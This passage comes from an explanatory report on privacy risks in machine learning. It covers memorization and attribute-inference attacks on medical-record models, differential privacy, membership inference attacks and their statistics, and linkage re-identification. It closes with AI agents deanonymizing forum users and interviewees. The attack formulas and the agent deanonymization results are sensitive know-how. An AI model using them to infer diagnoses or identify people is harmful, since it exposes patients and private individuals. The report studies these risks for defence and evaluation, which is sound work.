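| Infectious disease | 0.55 (0) | 0.67 (6) | 0.70 (8) | 0.74 (23) |
| Substance abuse | 0.62 (0) | 0.71 (49) | 0.72 (41) | 0.75 (162) |
| Mental illness | 0.60 (0) | 0.67 (8) | 0.68 (11) | 0.72 (202) |

An attacker who knew only a patient's demographic details learned very little. Given 50 codes, the model flagged 162 patients for substance abuse and was right about 58% of them, although fewer than 7% of all patients had that diagnosis. It still missed more than 90% of the patients who had it.

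A model that had memorized nothing could produce the same pattern, just as a doctor would predict better after reading 50 entries than after ten. Tonekaboni and colleagues do not report these scores for patients outside the training data, so their results are not enough to calculate Anonymeter's R.

The researchers therefore looked at individual cases. One prompt included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV in more than 30% of the continuations. They considered this reasonable, since low counts are common in people with HIV. Another prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who was transferred to the emergency department and soon discharged. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the continuations. The researchers saw nothing in the prompt to justify this, so they flagged the case as possible memorization.

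That case is weaker than it sounds. A doctor might well ask about alcohol when a 48-year-old keeps falling, and 31% is barely over the threshold. If the model had memorized the patient's record, the figure would probably be much higher.

### Changing the patient's age

The perturbation test, designed for cases like this one, changes a detail that helps identify the patient, such as age, and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. A model that has learned a general pattern should make nearly the same prediction for a patient who is a year older, but the prediction may change sharply if the model has memorized one person.

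Tonekaboni and colleagues discuss two examples, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, in which the model made similar predictions for patients of similar ages. The predicted probability of alcohol abuse fell for much older patients, as it would if the model had learned a general pattern.

To check that the test could detect memorization, they also built a toy model with a planted rule that whenever a sequence of digits began with 0 and 1, the model went on to produce the rare digit 9. Changing the first digit reduced the share of outputs containing a 9 from 100% to about 2.5%. The test detected the memorization, but the researchers had tied it to the digit they changed. A real model's memorized output about a patient might depend instead on a rare procedure or an unusual series of blood tests, and then changing the age would make no difference.

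The study did not confirm that EHRMamba2 had memorized any individual patient. The two rare codes that needed a closer look were for dependence on sedatives and for a mild manic episode. Each code practically names the sensitive diagnosis being tested for, so a correct prediction is weak evidence of a leak. The results cover only one model and one collection of records, and a larger model trained many times on a smaller collection could behave differently.

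In MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says there is little risk of harm if an attacker must already know the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests. Someone with that much access to a patient's record has little need to attack a model. This is true of most outsiders, but less so of an insurer that holds several years of a patient's claims and wants to know about a more recent diagnosis, or of a relative who has seen part of the file.

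### Starting from scattered facts

Other attackers may know only a few things about a patient, perhaps from social media. In *Fragments to Facts*, Rosenblatt, Han and colleagues (2025) tested what such an attacker could learn from a language model fine-tuned on medical conversations and their summaries. They used 948 conversations for training and extracted the medical terms from each, including conditions, drugs and symptoms. The attacker knows some of a patient's terms, in no particular order, and wants to find out whether another term belongs to the same patient.

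The attacker puts the known terms into a prompt about a patient's medical summary and checks what probability the model gives to the new term. A high probability alone would prove little, since many people with diabetes also have high blood pressure. The first attack therefore compares the target model with a "shadow" model, fine-tuned on similar conversations that do not include the patient's:

likelihood ratio = p_target(term | known terms) ÷ p_shadow(term | known terms)

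This resembles the comparison in *TRAP*, but the attacker does not need the text around the secret. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the target model learned the term from its own training data.

The second attack, called PRISM, tries to reduce false alarms by adding "world" models, which have trained on neither set of conversations and show how often the terms go together in general. It calculates

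score = [p_world − p_shadow × (1 − m)] ÷ m

where m is an estimate, based on the likelihood ratio, of the probability that the patient's record was in the training data. The formula comes from treating p_world as an average over models that did and did not train on the record. Rosenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that this involves several rough approximations, so the score is useful for ranking terms but is not a true probability.

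As a benchmark, they also trained a classifier on labelled examples that a real attacker would probably not have. The table shows the share of true terms that each method found when allowed to wrongly accept 2% of the false ones. Random guessing would find 2%.

| Target model | Likelihood ratio | PRISM | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.3% | 4.4% | 6.3% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 9.5% | 4.3% | 8.2% |
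| Mistral 7B | 2.9% | 4.2% | 5.5% |

Overall, the attacks missed at least nine-tenths of the true terms, but the results differed greatly between common and rare terms. In the Llama model, the likelihood ratio found 17.5% of the terms that occurred only once in the training data, and 34.4% with a 5% false alarm rate. For terms that occurred more than once, it found 2.5% at the stricter setting, while PRISM found 5.6%. A rare term is likely to be missing from the shadow model's training data, so the ratio rises sharply when the target model was trained on it.

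The risk these rates pose to a patient depends on what share of the attacker's guesses are true to begin with. If an attacker tests 1,000 rare terms and 50 are true, using the likelihood ratio would lead them to accept about nine of the true terms and 19 false ones. About a third of the accepted terms would be correct, compared with one in 20 of the original guesses. That is too unreliable to prove anything about one patient, but an insurer might still use the results to decide whom to turn away.

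### Did the model connect the fact to the patient?

Some of the reported inferences could have been made without a leak. In one, the attacker knew that a patient had seizures, tremors and sudden losses of consciousness, and correctly inferred epilepsy, as a medical student could have done. In another, the attacker inferred seizures from swelling, rashes, vomiting and pain, which is harder to explain by general medical knowledge.

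Another problem is that Rosenblatt and colleagues took the false terms from conversations that the target model had not trained on. A high score for a true term may therefore show only that the term appeared in somebody's record in the training data. The attack would then reveal that some patient had a rare condition without connecting it to the patient in question.

Another of their experiments makes this more plausible. They tested the attack on a Llama model trained once on each conversation, and replaced 75% of the attacker's known terms with incorrect ones. PRISM's ranking score, on the same scale as the health-record results, fell only from 0.68 to 0.65. If an attacker can be wrong about most of a patient's history and do nearly as well, the attack may depend only slightly on who the patient is. Rosenblatt and colleagues instead see the result as a sign that the attack tolerates mistakes.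 A better control would use terms from other patients in the training data, so that the target model would have seen the true and false terms equally often.

The attack also requires token probabilities and a shadow model trained on similar conversations, which few outsiders could get. It worked better on larger models and on models that had trained on the data repeatedly. It worked less well on court documents, where the terms are closer to everyday language.

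### Differential privacy

All these comparisons ask how different a model would be without a particular record. Differential privacy is a way to limit that difference in advance. It is a mathematical condition on the training process, which must satisfy

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

Here D and D′ are any two datasets that differ by one record, M is the randomized training process, and S is any set of possible results. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of a result, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for exceptions. The inequality must hold whichever dataset includes the record.

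Suppose a model trained without Ruth Calder's letter has a 5% chance of naming epilepsy when someone asks about her. The table shows the highest chance that differential privacy allows, ignoring δ, if the letter is added to the training data.

| ε | e^ε | Highest chance with the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 36.9% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95% |

The limit in the last row comes from applying the inequality to the chance that the model does not name epilepsy. The limits in the table are worst cases, and the actual change is usually much smaller. NIST's definition does not say how large an improvement should cause concern. With differential privacy, somebody has to decide that by choosing ε.

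The inequality puts no limit on the first 5%. If medical knowledge and Calder's drug already gave her a 50% chance of having epilepsy, a model could report that with perfect differential privacy. Jayaraman and Evans's results with differential privacy are consistent with its guarantee, because the networks could still learn which attributes go together and attackers could use those patterns.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how a model learns. In ordinary training, each example shifts the model's parameters. Differentially private training limits the size of each example's shift and adds random noise to the total. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) announced a model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained this way from the start, with an ε of at most 2. The technical report, also titled *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), describes a test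 in which the model was given 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples. It never reproduced the next 50, even when the researchers allowed differences of up to 10%.

The protection reduced the model's performance. VaultGemma scored 11% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for a similar-sized Google model without differential privacy. Overall, it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

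Differential privacy also weakened the attacks on scattered facts. When Rosenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Llama model with an ε of 3, the likelihood ratio found only 0.9% of the true terms at the 2% false-alarm rate, which is worse than random guessing. PRISM still found 4.0% and the classifier 4.4%. Some of this success probably comes from general medical patterns, which differential privacy allows a model to learn.

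A fall in the number of leaks can also have other causes. Szep and colleagues found that differential privacy cut the number of names their model produced from the German discharge summaries by more than 60%. That would put the count below what the original model produced before training on the summaries. Their private models sometimes repeated themselves, which would also reduce the count. Training was also unstable, and results varied widely between runs.

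### Facts that appear in many records

Differential privacy protects one unit of data at a time, and the developer decides what counts as a unit. For VaultGemma, the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and McKenna explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that appears in many.

According to *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020), a process that protects one record with a given ε protects a group of k records with kε. If Calder's epilepsy appears in five letters and each has an ε of 2, the five together have an ε of 10. The guarantee then allows the letters to make an output up to e^10 (about 22,000) times as likely, so the model could go from almost never naming her diagnosis to nearly always naming it.

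Exact copies have the same effect. Google's developers gave some sources more weight, so a single document could enter VaultGemma's training data up to seven times. The guarantee applies to each copy separately, so the combined ε for a sequence that appeared seven times could be as high as 14.

This is partly intentional, because a useful model has to learn facts that many documents repeat. But the inequality is the same for the capital of France as for a rumour about someone's health that appears on 100 web pages. If Fernando's phone number came from an old business listing with many copies, differential privacy for each sequence might not have stopped a model from learning it.

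A hospital could choose a larger unit and treat all of a patient's letters as one record. Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting each user's data as a whole when a developer knows which data belong to which user. The larger unit would cover all five of Calder's letters, but it would require more noise or produce a less useful model. It still would not fully cover facts about her in other people's files. If her sister's neurologist also wrote in a letter that Ruth has epilepsy, that letter would belong to her sister's unit, and the model could learn Ruth's diagnosis from both sisters' letters.

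## When is it a disclosure that someone was in the training data?

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a model was trained on a particular record by looking for that record's effect on the model. Differential privacy limits this effect. The attacker usually has a copy of the record already, so a correct answer reveals only what the records in the training data have in common. Learning that Ruth Calder is in a general collection of web pages reveals almost nothing about her, but learning that she is in a dataset of people with epilepsy reveals her diagnosis, even if her record never mentions it.

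### One person's DNA in a mixture

The concern began in genetics. Forensic scientists sometimes need to know whether a suspect's DNA is in a sample that many people have left behind. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, used positions in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter. At each position, a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant, which gives a frequency of 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers compared this with the variant's frequency in the mixture and in a reference population of similar ancestry:

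D = |person − reference population| − |person − mixture|

A positive D means that the person is closer to the mixture than to the reference population. Suppose the variant's frequency is 0.30 in the reference population and 0.31 in the mixture, and the person carries two copies. D is then 0.70 − 0.69 = 0.01, which could easily be chance. But the method averages D over as many as 500,000 positions, which makes even a very slight lean towards the mixture easy to distinguish from chance. In laboratory mixtures of DNA from more than 40 people, it identified every contributor, including some who had supplied well under 1% of the DNA, with no false positives.

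Geneticists had been publishing frequencies like these from disease studies, partly to hide who took part. Homer and colleagues showed that anyone with a person's genetic profile could use the published frequencies to check whether that person was in a study. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, trace the basic idea of membership inference to this work.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a model helps doctors choose the dose of a medicine for a particular disease, and anyone who learns that a patient's record helped train it may learn that the patient has the disease. Their attack on models trained on Texas hospital records was right more than 70% of the time.

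### What membership reveals

The same correct answer about Calder can be trivial or serious.

| Training data | What membership reveals about Calder |
|---|---|
| A general web crawl | A page that the attacker already has was in the crawl |
| Letters from every department of a hospital | She has been a patient there |
| Records of an epilepsy clinic's patients | She very probably has epilepsy |
| A study with equal numbers of people with and without epilepsy | There is an even chance that she has epilepsy |

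The chance that someone in a dataset has a condition is roughly the share of people in the dataset who have it. Suppose one person in 100 has epilepsy, but half the participants in a study do. Learning that someone took part in the study raises the chance that they have epilepsy from 1% to 50%. A study can therefore expose its participants even if many of them are healthy.

The attacker's starting information matters just as much. Someone who needs the neurologist's letter to run the test can already read the diagnosis in it. The danger is greater when the attacker has only harmless-looking information, such as a genetic profile or a page of normal blood tests, and the dataset supplies the diagnosis. Calder's case also differs from that of Rick, the smoker who would have paid higher premiums whether or not he had joined the study. Leaving Calder's record out of the training data would have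 protected her, so the disclosure would count as a breach of confidentiality under NIST's definition.

### A guessing game

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes membership inference as a game. One player trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training data or from new data of the same kind. The attacker receives the record and queries the model before guessing where the record came from, which a random guess would get right half the time.

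The simplest attack uses the model's confidence. For a text, the score is

score = average of log P(token | the tokens before it)

and the attacker guesses "member" if the score is above a chosen threshold. Training raises the probability of the training text, so members score higher on average. But the score mainly measures how predictable a text is. A letter made up of the hospital's standard wording would score well even if the model had never trained on it.

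Carlini and colleagues tried this attack on a model that sorts small photographs into categories. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of photographs with the best scores, where it should have been most reliable.

Their own attack, LiRA (short for likelihood ratio attack), corrects for predictability. The attacker trains many reference models, half of them with the record and half without it, and notes how confident each one is about the record. The attacker then fits a bell curve to each half and calculates

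Λ = likelihood of the target model's confidence under the "with" curve ÷ its likelihood under the "without" curve

Suppose models trained without Calder's letter give it an average score of −2.0, models trained with it give it an average of −1.8, and both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the target model gives it −1.8, the likelihood ratio is about 7.4, which is fairly good evidence of membership. A more predictable letter might average −1.2 in both groups of models. The target model's score would then be higher, but the ratio would be close to 1, so the attacker would learn almost nothing.

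Training new models for every record takes a lot of computation. Attackers can reduce this by using only models trained without the record, which they can prepare in advance, and checking whether the target model is unusually confident by comparison. This version performed only slightly worse.

### Why an average can hide a serious leak

Researchers often summarise an attack by its AUC (area under the curve), the ranking score used in the health-record tests. Here, it is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member.

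AUC describes average performance, so it can hide an attack that works very well on a few people. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary attacks on a million people. The first exposes 1,000 known people by determining without error whether each was in the training data, and guesses at random about everyone else. The second has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person, which makes it useless, yet its overall accuracy is the same as the first's.

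"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends fixing a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members the attack wrongly flags) and reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members it correctly flags). At a false-positive rate of 0.1% on the photographs, LiRA found 8.4% of the members and the simple confidence attack found none. An older attack that concentrated on unusual images found 2.2%, although its overall accuracy was lower than the simple attack's.

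### What a positive result is worth

Suppose an epilepsy clinic trains a model on its patients' blood-test reports, which don't mention epilepsy. An insurer has similar reports for 10,000 applicants, and 100 of these reports are in the training data. Before any attack, each applicant has a 1% chance of being in the training data. The insurer runs an attack with a true-positive rate of 10%.

| | False-positive rate of 1% | False-positive rate of 0.1% |
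|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Non-members flagged | 99 | about 10 |
| Chance that a flagged applicant is a member | 9% | 50% |

The general formula, with the prior being the chance of membership before the test, is

P(member | flagged) = (TPR × prior) ÷ [TPR × prior + FPR × (1 − prior)]

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The attack finds the same ten people in both columns. The difference is in how many others it flags with them, and an AUC can hide that difference. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) makes the same point about audits: an attack can separate members from non-members well on average and still be unsuitable if most of its positive results are wrong.

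A 9% chance doesn't prove that any one applicant was in the training data, but it is nine times the chance before the test. An insurer that turned away all 109 flagged applicants would harm ten people whose membership had leaked and 99 whom the test had flagged by mistake. A negative result lowers the chance of membership only from 1% to 0.9%, so it isn't reassuring either.

The probability that someone with a positive result was in the training data depends as much on the prior probability of membership as on the attack. If the insurer had already narrowed its list so that half the people on it were in the training data, a positive result at the 1% false-positive rate would mean a 91% chance of membership.

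### Strong attacks on language models

LiRA needs many reference models, so for years researchers tried it only on small systems and used weaker attacks on language models. When those attacks failed, nobody could tell whether the models were safe or the attacks were poor. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They used the GPT-2 design and trained each model for one pass over web text, with about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently.

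| Model size (parameters) | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1 billion | 0.553 |

The researchers increased the training data in proportion to model size, so they expected the attack to work about equally well at every size. It always beat chance and its AUC never reached 0.7, but the results varied widely. When models of different sizes were given the same amount of data, the larger ones were consistently easier to attack. Repetition also made the attack much more effective, with the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rising from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes through the same data.

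Many records had a chance of detection close to one half, and the guess about a record could change when the researchers retrained the same kind of model with the data in a different order.

Membership was also a poor guide to other leaks. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members, 713 were in the training data. None was realistically extractable, because even the easiest would take an attacker about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing the text. Extraction attacks do use membership scores to pick out likely training text from a model's outputs, but a high score doesn't mean the model will produce the text.

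Those 713 correct guesses also came from a test in which half the candidates were in the training data. If only 1% had been, guesses based on equally strong evidence would have been right about 2% of the time.

### One document among 50 billion tokens

The models in that experiment were trained on far less text than commercial ones. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2 1B, an open model already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They repeated the next stage of its training, which uses 50 billion tokens, but replaced a small part of the data with their own documents. They wrote these replacements into the data by choosing one document at random from each of 7,814 pairs of similar length and difficulty. The official model, trained on the same data apart from the replacements, served as a nearly perfect reference.

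For documents inserted once, the model's confidence alone gave an AUC of 0.519. Comparing it with the reference raised the AUC to 0.767, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the attack found only 3.8% of the members. If 5% of the candidates were members, a flagged document would have a 17% chance of being a member.

Short, formulaic posts from a question-and-answer site were much easier to detect. With a separate threshold for these posts, the attack found 52%. Repetition again made detection easier. Among scientific papers, the attack found about 6% of those inserted once, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, although the last two figures are each based on only about 100 pairs.

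Evidence from several documents adds up quickly. With only thirteen matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. This could matter for a patient with a thick file, because someone who held a dozen of her letters could pool the results. They would also need comparable letters from outside the training data and a close reference model, which few people outside the hospital could get.

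### Newer attacks and fine-tuned models

Newer attacks look at individual tokens instead of averaging over a whole text. Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs* explains one called CAMIA, published in 2025. If a passage has already mentioned Harry Potter several times, a model can easily predict "Potter" after "Harry", so its confidence is weak evidence that the passage was in the training data. Confidence is better evidence when the earlier text gives few clues. CAMIA tracks how the model's uncertainty changes through the passage and adjusts for repetition. In a test on scientific papers with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the true-positive rate from 20% to 32% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

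That advantage did not carry over to a stricter test. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 attacks on models with up to 32 billion parameters, using members and non-members matched for wording and, where possible, for date and quality. A version of CAMIA trained on labelled examples and a much older method both reached an average AUC of 0.68. The older method compares the model's confidence with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.

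Fine-tuned models are easier to attack, because developers train them on a small collection and attackers can often use the original model as a reference. HT-MIA, which Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026), in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, introduced, uses only the tokens that the fine-tuned model finds hardest to predict:

score = share of the hardest tokens to which the fine-tuned model gives a higher probability than the original model does

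The researchers tested it on two public collections of clinical notes, one of them synthetic. The table shows the AUC, with the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate in brackets.

| Fine-tuned model | Augmented Clinical Notes | Asclepius (synthetic notes) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.87 (42.5%) | 0.73 (8.2%) |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.88 (38.4%) | 0.73 (4.8%) |
| GPT-2 | 0.70 (5.2%) | 0.57 (1.8%) |

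In the insurer example, a true-positive rate of 42.5% would raise a flagged applicant's chance of membership from 9% to 30%. Little of this increase is due to the new method. On the same notes and the same Llama model, the simple confidence attack found 31.5% of the members, and an older attack that uses a comparison with the original model found 38.8%. Jawad and colleagues acknowledge that HT-MIA often does worse than two other recent attacks at low false-positive rates. The choice of data made a much larger difference than the choice of attack.

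HT-MIA requires token probabilities and a reference model that divides text into the same tokens, so it mainly threatens models that anyone can download. Differentially private training reduced its AUC on the Qwen model from 0.88 to 0.50, which is chance. But the training used an ε of 100, which is so high that the formal guarantee is almost meaningless. The result is weak evidence about what a better attack could do, and a developer who showed a regulator only such a result could make a model look safer than it is.

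### Tests that detected the date

Some earlier results looked much stronger than these because the members and non-members differed in other ways. For non-members, researchers often used texts written after the model's training ended, which the model could not have trained on. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, compares Wikipedia text from before 2017 with text from after 2023. An attack can separate the two groups based on mentions of recent events. Banaei and colleagues cite a study by Das and others in which simple classifiers beat the published attacks on several such benchmarks without using the model.

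Shi and colleagues ran the same check on their matched texts, and a classifier given only the words did no better than chance. When they deliberately mismatched the groups, the AUC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42, which is more than the gap between a typical result on matched texts and chance.

Differences in topic can mislead even an attacker with an excellent reference model. Banaei and colleagues added so many scientific papers to the training data that the model also assigned higher probability to papers outside it. This side effect was larger than the effect of training on a particular paper. When they compared 13 papers that were not in the training data with posts from the question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. The same error could occur with a hospital's model, which would assign higher probability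 to any letter in the hospital's style, including letters to patients whose records the developers had left out.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, also found that attacks on older models often flagged non-members that closely resembled a member. If an attack flags one of Calder's letters only because the model trained on a similar letter of hers, the attacker is wrong about the letter tested but right that her data was in the training set. If the similar letter belongs to another patient, the attacker draws a false conclusion about Calder.

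### Why a positive result is not proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that these attacks can't give convincing evidence that a commercial model used someone's data. To persuade a judge, the accuser must show that the attack's result would be unlikely if the developer had left the data out. That requires knowing how the same model would behave without the data. The accuser can't retrain the model to find out, because the training data and methods are secret and retraining costs too much.

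The usual substitutes all have weaknesses. Newer texts differ from the training data in date and topic. Texts from just before and just after the end of training are more alike, but if the developer collected that source years earlier, neither group was in the training data. Others propose comparing a published work with the author's unreleased drafts. In response, Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the version with "Harry Potter", because reviews, fan sites and encyclopedias are full of that name.

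This argument is strong on proof but weaker on privacy, because an insurer choosing whom to turn away can use a better guess than it had before, even without proof. It is also weaker when the developer cooperates. A hospital could leave randomly chosen letters out of training and later measure how often an attack wrongly flags them as training data.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence: long passages that the model reproduces word for word, hidden statistical patterns (watermarks) that the owner added to the text before publishing it, and random canaries, the planted values that testers also use to measure exposure. If the model ranks the owner's canary among the top k of N equally likely values, the chance of a false accusation is at most

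k ÷ N

A patient number could serve as a ready-made canary if the hospital assigns its numbers at random. There are 100 million possible numbers beginning with "KD", so a model that had not trained on Calder's number would have a one-in-a-million chance of ranking it among the top 100. Such a ranking would not show which of her letters the developers had used, since the number appears in all of them. If the model had trained only on an epilepsy clinic's records, it would not matter to her which letter they had used, because the use of any one would reveal her diagnosis.

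## How do harmless fragments add up to an identified person?

In a linkage attack, the attacker starts with a fragment that doesn't name anyone and matches it to a source that does, whereas an attacker who tests for membership usually already has a named person's record. Suppose a model outputs part of a hospital letter that gives a patient's sex, birth date, postcode and diagnosis. If only one person on a list of local voters has that sex, birth date and postcode, the attacker can probably match the diagnosis to a name, even though neither source contains both.

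The second source can be cheap. For *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. The list gave the name, address, postcode, birth date and sex of 54,805 people. At the time, many US states sold or shared hospital records that left out names but often kept the patient's postcode, birth date and sex.

### Counting the people who fit

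A rough formula shows how quickly a few facts narrow the search:

expected matches = population × share with attribute 1 × share with attribute 2 × …

The table starts with a city of one million people and adds one fact at a time. The last column gives the information in bits, as for the identity numbers earlier.

| Fact | Share of people | People who still fit | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 1.0 |
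| Birth year | 1 in 80 | 6,250 | 6.3 |
| Occupation | 1 in 500 | 12.5 | 9.0 |
| District | 1 in 20 | 0.6 | 4.3 |

If the attacker knows that the facts describe a real resident, the final 0.6 is the number of other people who can be expected to fit as well. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, give exact formulas for what follows from this. If n is the population and p is the share of people with the whole combination, then

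chance that the person is unique = (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

chance that a match is correct = [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] ÷ (n × p)

With all four facts, there is a 54% chance that no one else fits, and an attacker who picks someone who fits has a 74% chance of being right. The second figure is higher because an attacker choosing between two people is still right half the time. Without the district, the attacker's chance of being right falls to 8%.

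Sweeney identified the medical records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, from his postcode, birth date and sex. Rocher and colleagues estimate that Weld had a 58% chance of being the only person with that combination, and that Sweeney's match had a 77% chance of being correct. If the records had also shown that he had five children, that second figure would have been 99.8%.

### Related attributes and wrong ones

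The formula assumes that the attributes are independent, meaning that people with one attribute are no more or less likely to have another. When attributes are related, each share has to come from the people who already fit:

expected matches = population × P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × …

Suppose nine-tenths of the people in the occupation are women. The district would then have about 1.1 women and 0.1 men with the right birth year and occupation. A woman who matches both would have a 32% chance of being unique, and a man would have an 88% chance. The simple formula gives 54% for both.

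Age and place are related in the same way. In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle (2006) found that the typical American under 50 belonged to a group of about 200 people with the same sex, postcode and birth year. But a 19-year-old woman in the university town of College Station, Texas, shared all three with 3,744 others. Combinations can also be much rarer than their parts. Sweeney mentions a postcode in Illinois where the census recorded only two Black women.

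A wrong attribute can do more damage than a missing one. If the model gives the wrong occupation, the right person no longer fits all four facts, but there is still a 33% chance that exactly one other resident does and looks like a perfect match. An attacker who allows for any one of the four facts to be wrong keeps the right person on the list, but the list grows to about 374 people.

### How many people are unique?

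Sweeney estimated from the 1990 US census that postcode, sex and full birth date could single out 87% of Americans. Replacing the postcode with the town reduced this to 53%, and replacing it with the county reduced it to 18%. Golle repeated the calculation with postcodes and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000, but could not explain the difference from Sweeney's result. The census tables did not include birthdays, so Golle assumed births were spread evenly over the year.

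| What the attacker knows, besides sex | Unique within a postcode | Unique within a county |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Birth year and month | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Full birth date | 63.3% | 14.8% |

Whichever estimate is right, a full birth date reveals far more than a birth year. If Ruth Calder's village has 800 people, about five women there were born in 1968, but the chance that one of the others shares her birthday is about 1%.

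Movement records are even more distinctive. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied 15 months of location data for 1.5 million people, with places recorded to the nearest phone antenna and times to the hour. Four points were enough to single out 95% of them. Making the data coarser helped little, because uniqueness fell roughly with the tenth root of the resolution. By that rule, data ten times coarser would still be about 79% as identifying.

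Rocher and colleagues estimated that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. They fitted a statistical model to census samples to estimate how rare each combination was in the whole population. They tested the method on only 1% of the records from each of 210 populations that they could count in full. Among people rated more than 95% likely to be unique, about 7% on average were not.

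### Unique in the data or in the population

Critics object that being unique in a dataset is different from being identified. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes this point about a later study of credit card records, in which four purchases singled out 90% of 1.1 million people. If those people came from a country with 22 million adults, the data covered only 5% of them. Suppose everyone in the country had one double with the same four purchases. Nobody would be unique, but 95% of the people in the data would appear to be, because their doubles would be missing from it. The article concludes that the true share of unique people could be below 1%.

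This is a valid warning, but the 1% is not a realistic estimate. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, proved that the method behind it always gives the lowest possible figure. In their test on real location data, two points singled out 86% of people in a sample of 200,000. From that sample, the method predicted 30% for a million people, but the actual figure was about 70%. They estimate that four points would single out 93% of people in a population of 60 million, with a guaranteed minimum of 22%.

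Even someone who is unique in the whole population is safe from an attacker who doesn't know the facts that make them unique. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018) describes a test that matched the movements of 2 million people against two real outside datasets. The best of seven existing methods identified only about 20%.

The sampling objection also fails if the attacker knows that the target is in the data. As *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) points out, a unique match must then be the target's record. With a language model, the attacker could learn that the target is in the data from a membership attack, or the target might mention having been treated at the hospital.

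### Identification by AI agents

Linkage used to take expertise and much time, particularly when the clues were scattered through ordinary writing. An AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as web search, now does much of this work by itself. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then asked an agent to identify each person. They also tested agents on 33 interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed, but had to judge for themselves whether those matches were right.

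*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) avoided that problem by generating 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people, and tested 15 model setups. In the table, recall is the share of people whom the agent correctly identified, and precision is the share of its identifications that were correct.

| Test | Recall | Precision | Cost or time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues, forum users | 67% | 90% | $1–4 |
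| Lermen and colleagues, scientists | 27% | 82% | $1–4 |
| Wen and Li, five best setups | 47–48% | 89–97% for confident answers from six strong setups | 41–258 seconds |

Each correct identification of a forum user cost about $1.50 to $6, including the cost of failed attempts. The models' own confidence made the results much more useful to an attacker. For the six setups in the last row, precision across all suggested names was only 18–45%.

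These recall rates would be lower for most people, because the forum users had not hidden their identities, and Wen and Li chose people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. When Wen and Li examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they found 43 plausible matches (3.4%), which they could not confirm. Recall also depends on how much a person has written. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues matched accounts by the films people discussed. At 90% precision, they found 3.1% of the people whose two accounts had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

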